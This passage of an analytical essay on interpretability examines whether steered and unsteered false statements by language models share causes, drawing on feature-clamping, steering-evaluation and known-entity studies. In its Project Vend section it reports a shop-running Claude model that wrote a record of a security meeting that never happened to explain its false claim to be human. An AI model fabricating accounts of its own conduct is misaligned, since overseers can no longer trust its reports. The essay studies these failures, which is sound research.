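With r at 13.5%, the highest rate for the unsteered Llama, the likelihood ratio is about 1.16. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model believed its claim would move only to about 54%. At the steered model's rate of 3%, they would move to less than 51%. These rates come from replies about household tasks and arithmetic, so the rate for identity claims could differ. But unless clamped models retract such claims far more often, Claude's failure to retract its answer is almost no evidence about whether it believed it.

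## What an induced fault shows about ordinary false statements

Unsteered language models regularly make false statements, such as invented court cases and wrong dates, usually in the same confident tone they use for true ones. The bridge claim could be read as an artificially induced version of these errors, which would suggest that ordinary false statements also come from an internal fault.

1. Researchers know what caused the bridge claim.
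2. That cause involved no aim to deceive and no gap in the model's knowledge.
3. So an internal fault can be enough to produce an earnest falsehood.
4. Ordinary earnest falsehoods have causes of the same kind.

"Earnest" here only means that the speaker isn't trying to mislead anyone, which is less than sincerity requires.

Step 2 is fairly secure, since Claude answered the same question correctly without the clamp and had no reason to mislead anyone.

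### From "can cause" to "usually causes"

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A doctor can give a volunteer a fever by injecting a bacterial toxin. This shows that a person can have a fever without an infection, but not how many people in a waiting room got their fevers from an injection.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let F be the event that a fault of this kind occurs during a reply, and E the event that the reply contains an earnest falsehood. The share of earnest falsehoods that involve such a fault is

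P(F | E) = P(E | F) · P(F) / P(E)

The bridge experiment is evidence about P(E | F), the chance of an earnest falsehood given the fault. Step 4 is about P(F | E), the chance that the fault is present given an earnest falsehood, which also depends on how often the fault occurs when nobody is steering the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of replies contain an earnest falsehood and that the fault always produces one. The fault would then be present in 0.05% of those falsehoods if it occurred in one reply in 100,000, and in half of them if it occurred in one reply in 100. The experiment doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because the researchers induced the fault themselves by turning on the clamp.

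Step 3 is still useful because people who catch a model saying something false often reason that it must have been lying if it knew better. The bridge claim is a counterexample, so this inference isn't safe.

### How well anyone knows the cause

The researchers caused the bridge claim by moving the model's activations a known amount along a known direction. It is less clear what that direction represents, or how moving the activations led the model to make a claim about itself.

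Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge label by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored much better than weak ones. By one reading of the published scores, text that activates the feature to any degree typically has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activity might reflect uncertainty in the model about whether the bridge is relevant, or it might come from related landmarks, interference between features or flaws in the autoencoder.

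This is only a mild problem for step 1, because the clamp was far stronger than any of these weak activations. It is a bigger problem for step 4, because a bridge feature that misfired in an ordinary conversation would probably do so weakly, and at that strength nobody can be confident that its activity means "bridge".

A feature's label can also be wrong even when the feature is strongly active. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results in Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders. The basic method worked. Strengthening a coffee feature changed the model's stated favorite drink from a margarita to coffee, and the feature also responded to coffee in German and Japanese. But another feature, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was active on the word "coffin", and when the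 researchers strongly suppressed it, the model avoided that word in a sentence about a funeral and used words like "casket" instead.

The bridge feature probably doesn't have this flaw, since it responds to photographs and to languages that write the bridge's name in other scripts. But Ronge and colleagues also found that well-labeled features can have odd effects. They gave the model the opening "My favorite sport is", which it normally completed with baseball. A tennis feature produced soccer at a strength of 1 and tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and broken syntax at 8. Strengthening a pigeon feature made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird, at every strength they tried.

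These failures are selected examples, and so is the successful bridge claim. Ronge and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a representative survey, so their paper can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It does show that failures are easy to find.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured the success of steering more systematically in four small models. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favorite dad joke, that could accommodate almost any concept. Because such prompts make steering easy, they describe their results as a kind of upper bound. Success still varied between features and between models. On simple concepts, autoencoder features did worse than methods that read an activation directly as words, and Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to bad labels. Steering also often made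 the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better than steering it.

#### Effects in the wrong place

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports the finding that matters most for the bridge claim. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, then gave it multiple-choice tests. Raising a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature labeled for immigration increased it by only 3.9%.

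Anthropic concludes that there is "a disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior". Turning a feature up may affect more than the subject it responds to, and may not affect that subject in the expected direction. For example, turning up the gender bias feature did not make the model less biased, although one might have hoped that greater awareness of bias would.

The clamp on the bridge feature made the bridge prominent, but it might also have weakened Claude's description of itself as an AI, much as the gender feature changed answers about age. If so, "the bridge feature caused the claim" would be true but incomplete. Nobody has measured how the clamp affected Claude's other self-descriptions.

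The Anthropic study covers only 29 features out of millions, and the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, which adds noise. In preliminary tests, prompts designed to change the model's views on abortion and immigration had side effects about as large as those of steering.

Step 1 is true if it means only that the clamp made the difference, and step 3 requires no more than that. Step 4 also depends on what kind of cause the clamp was, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

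### What would count as the same kind of cause

Step 4 is worth testing if "same kind" means that ordinary falsehoods also arise because some feature is active when it shouldn't be, or inactive when it should be active. If the phrase only means a cause inside the model, step 4 is true but uninteresting, because everything a model writes has such a cause. Step 4 is false if the phrase means a single feature held at ten times its natural maximum, since that doesn't happen in ordinary use.

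The clamp is a poor guide even to this version because it was so far outside the feature's natural range. In Anthropic's later study, Claude's scores on a general knowledge exam held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that for all 29 features. If those factors are in the same units as the original paper's, the bridge clamp was well into the damaging range. Anthropic also warns that adding to activations may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective, whereas an ordinary falsehood comes from a state that ordinary text produced.

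Changing a behavior also doesn't necessarily show where it normally comes from. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating the layers where a model stores a fact told them very little about which layer would be best to edit to change that fact. Researchers had been using one technique to locate facts and another to rewrite them, assuming that they should edit a fact where it is stored. Bhalla and colleagues cite this work when they argue for testing interventions directly, along with the observation that the features that best predict a behavior often aren't the ones that best control it.

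On two example sentences, Templeton and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.12 between how active each feature was and how much the output changed when they switched it off. A feature that is strongly active while a model says something false may therefore have had almost nothing to do with the falsehood.

#### A false statement that steering removed

Templeton and colleagues also ran an experiment on a false statement that Claude 3 Sonnet made without steering. They asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. It can't forget the word, because the word stays in the conversation, where the model can still read it.

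A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Clamping that feature at twice its maximum made Claude repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also made the answer accurate.

This is a false statement by a model about itself, made without any tampering, so it is closer to what step 4 is about than the bridge claim is. The remedy also shows that Claude could produce the true answer. But it doesn't show what caused the false one, because a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem. Two different features each fixed the answer, and the conflict feature was already active when the model answered falsely.

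To show that an ordinary falsehood comes from a misfire, researchers would need to find a feature that was wrongly active in an unsteered reply. Returning that feature to its proper value should correct the answer, and adjusting other features the same way shouldn't. This would be better evidence of the cause than correcting the answer by activating a different feature.

### Features for what a model knows

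The best case for step 4 comes from research on how models decide whether to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model recognizes a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and asked two Gemma 2 models about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

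For each feature they calculated a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A score of 1 would mean that the feature is active on every known name and no unknown one. They then chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories, to rule out features that worked only for basketball players. They did the same in reverse to find a feature for unknown names. The resulting features work across categories. One responds to LeBron James and to the film *12 Angry Men*, and the other responds to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to "20 Angry Men".

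These features help determine whether the model answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, raising the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma refuse almost every time. Raising the known-name feature made it refuse slightly less often. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown without this steering, but made up facts about him with it. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

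Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact about a person, certain attention heads copy the relevant information from the person's name to the end of the question. The unknown-name feature reduces those heads' attention to the name, so they copy less information.

Like the bridge clamp, this steering was very strong. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual vector it was added to. But Ferrando and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem because it adds no vector to the activations. They altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The unsteered model must therefore have been relying on that direction when it declined to answer. This is much better evidence about how a model normally works than anything in the bridge experiment.

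The induced fault also suggests how an ordinary falsehood could happen. When the model doesn't know an answer, it will invent one if the known-name feature is active or that feature's counterpart is inactive.

#### A natural misfire

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes what looks like a natural case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the study, the model declines to answer questions about people by default, and features that activate for familiar names switch this default off. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model couldn't recall his papers. The researchers could also get invented answers by turning on the same features for an unfamiliar name.

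Here a natural misfire and an induced one both produce a confident invention, and they seem to do so through the same features. This is the evidence step 4 requires, at least for invented facts about people and things whose names a model has seen. Nobody yet knows what share of all false answers arise this way.

The Karpathy case differs from the bridge claim in two ways. The bridge clamp supplied the false answer itself, whereas the known-name feature removes a check, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. The Karpathy case also involves missing knowledge, which the bridge case doesn't. If Haiku had known the titles of Karpathy's papers, switching off the refusal would have produced a true answer.

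In an earlier experiment, a negative clamp on the AI assistant feature made Claude say it was human. With that feature suppressed, the model said what most speakers in its training text would truthfully have said about themselves. If ordinary false identity claims have a counterpart among the steering experiments, it is more likely to be this one than the bridge experiment.

### False identity claims that nobody induced

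Chatbots sometimes name the wrong developer. A model may say that OpenAI made it when another company did. People usually suspect that its training data included a lot of text by or about ChatGPT. If so, the model learned from that text that assistants like it come from OpenAI, and it makes the false claim without any malfunction.

A stranger case comes from Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When employees pointed out that a language model couldn't do that, it became alarmed and tried to contact Anthropic's security team. It then wrote a record of a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal.

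The shopkeeper model certainly had the knowledge to identify itself correctly. Unlike the clamped Claude, it also acted on its false claim, at least briefly. It attributed the episode to tampering, but as far as anyone knows, only the clamped Claude had been tampered with. A model's own explanation for a false statement is therefore poor evidence of the cause.

### Competence failure and malfunction

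A language model can make a false statement because of a competence failure or a malfunction. In a competence failure, the model is working as trained but lacks the knowledge or skill it needs, much as a working pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't show a nine-digit sum. In a malfunction, part of the system isn't working as it was trained to, as when a stuck key makes a calculator give wrong answers to sums it was built to get right.

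The distinction is harder to apply to a language model because nobody wrote a specification for its parts. Training produced the known-name feature, presumably because recognizing a name usually goes along with knowing something about its owner. When the feature activates on Karpathy's name, it responds to a familiar name, as training shaped it to, but fails to indicate correctly whether the model has an answer. The error therefore looks like a competence failure if we judge the feature by what it responds to, and like a malfunction if we judge it by what it is for.

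Under the definition above, this is better described as a competence failure. The feature responded to a familiar name just as it had in training, but the rule it learned there was imperfect. This weakens step 4, because the best natural example then has a different kind of cause from the bridge claim. A clear malfunction in an unsteered model would be something like a memory error that corrupts a weight, and such errors probably cause few of the false things that chatbots say.

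Someone who judges malfunction by what a part is for can keep step 4. But nearly every mistake then counts as a malfunction, because nearly every mistake involves some part of the network failing to do something useful. We would then no longer learn anything special about mistakes from the bridge experiment.

#### Sorting the cases

Competence failure and malfunction explain how a false statement came about, while changed belief describes the state the model was in when it made the statement. A changed belief is therefore compatible with either explanation, just as a person can acquire a false belief from a stroke or from a bad teacher. This is why the table gives a separate test for each.

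| Explanation | Test | Bridge claim | Wrong developer | Shopkeeper's blazer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | The model defends the claim and reasons from it, and a reliable truth probe agrees | Nobody has tested it | Likely, if training taught the claim, though "changed" is the wrong word | Some sign of it, since the model acted on the claim |
| Competence failure | The unaltered model keeps making the error under different wordings, and training on the missing facts removes it | No, the model answers correctly without the clamp | Yes | Possibly, as a weak grip on its own identity over a long task |
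| Malfunction | The model normally answers correctly, and returning one part to its usual state restores the right answer | Yes | No sign of one | Unknown |

The bridge claim is a malfunction whatever Claude believed at the time. If the missing probe experiment showed that the clamped model represented the claim as true, the claim would be both a malfunction and a changed belief.

A model that names the wrong developer also fits two rows, because it has learned something false and is working as trained. Someone could test how deeply it holds the belief by asking which other products its maker sells or whose terms of use apply to it. If a model that falsely claims to be made by OpenAI answered with OpenAI's products and terms, it would be reasoning from the claim. If it named OpenAI only when asked "who made you?", it might just be repeating a common line from its training text.

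The shopkeeper is the hardest case to classify. Its usual answers about itself were presumably correct, so simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and nobody has identified a part that stopped working normally. The model could have taken on the role of a human shopkeeper, which need not involve a fault or a changed belief, but that doesn't easily explain why it tried to contact security when employees corrected it, unless the role included a person's alarm at being told he didn't exist. Weak ability seems the most likely of the explanations in the table. The model had to keep track of what it was over a long stretch of work that a person would usually do, and at some point it failed. Recordings of its activations from before, during and after the episode could show whether one feature had changed or its whole portrayal of the Assistant had shifted.
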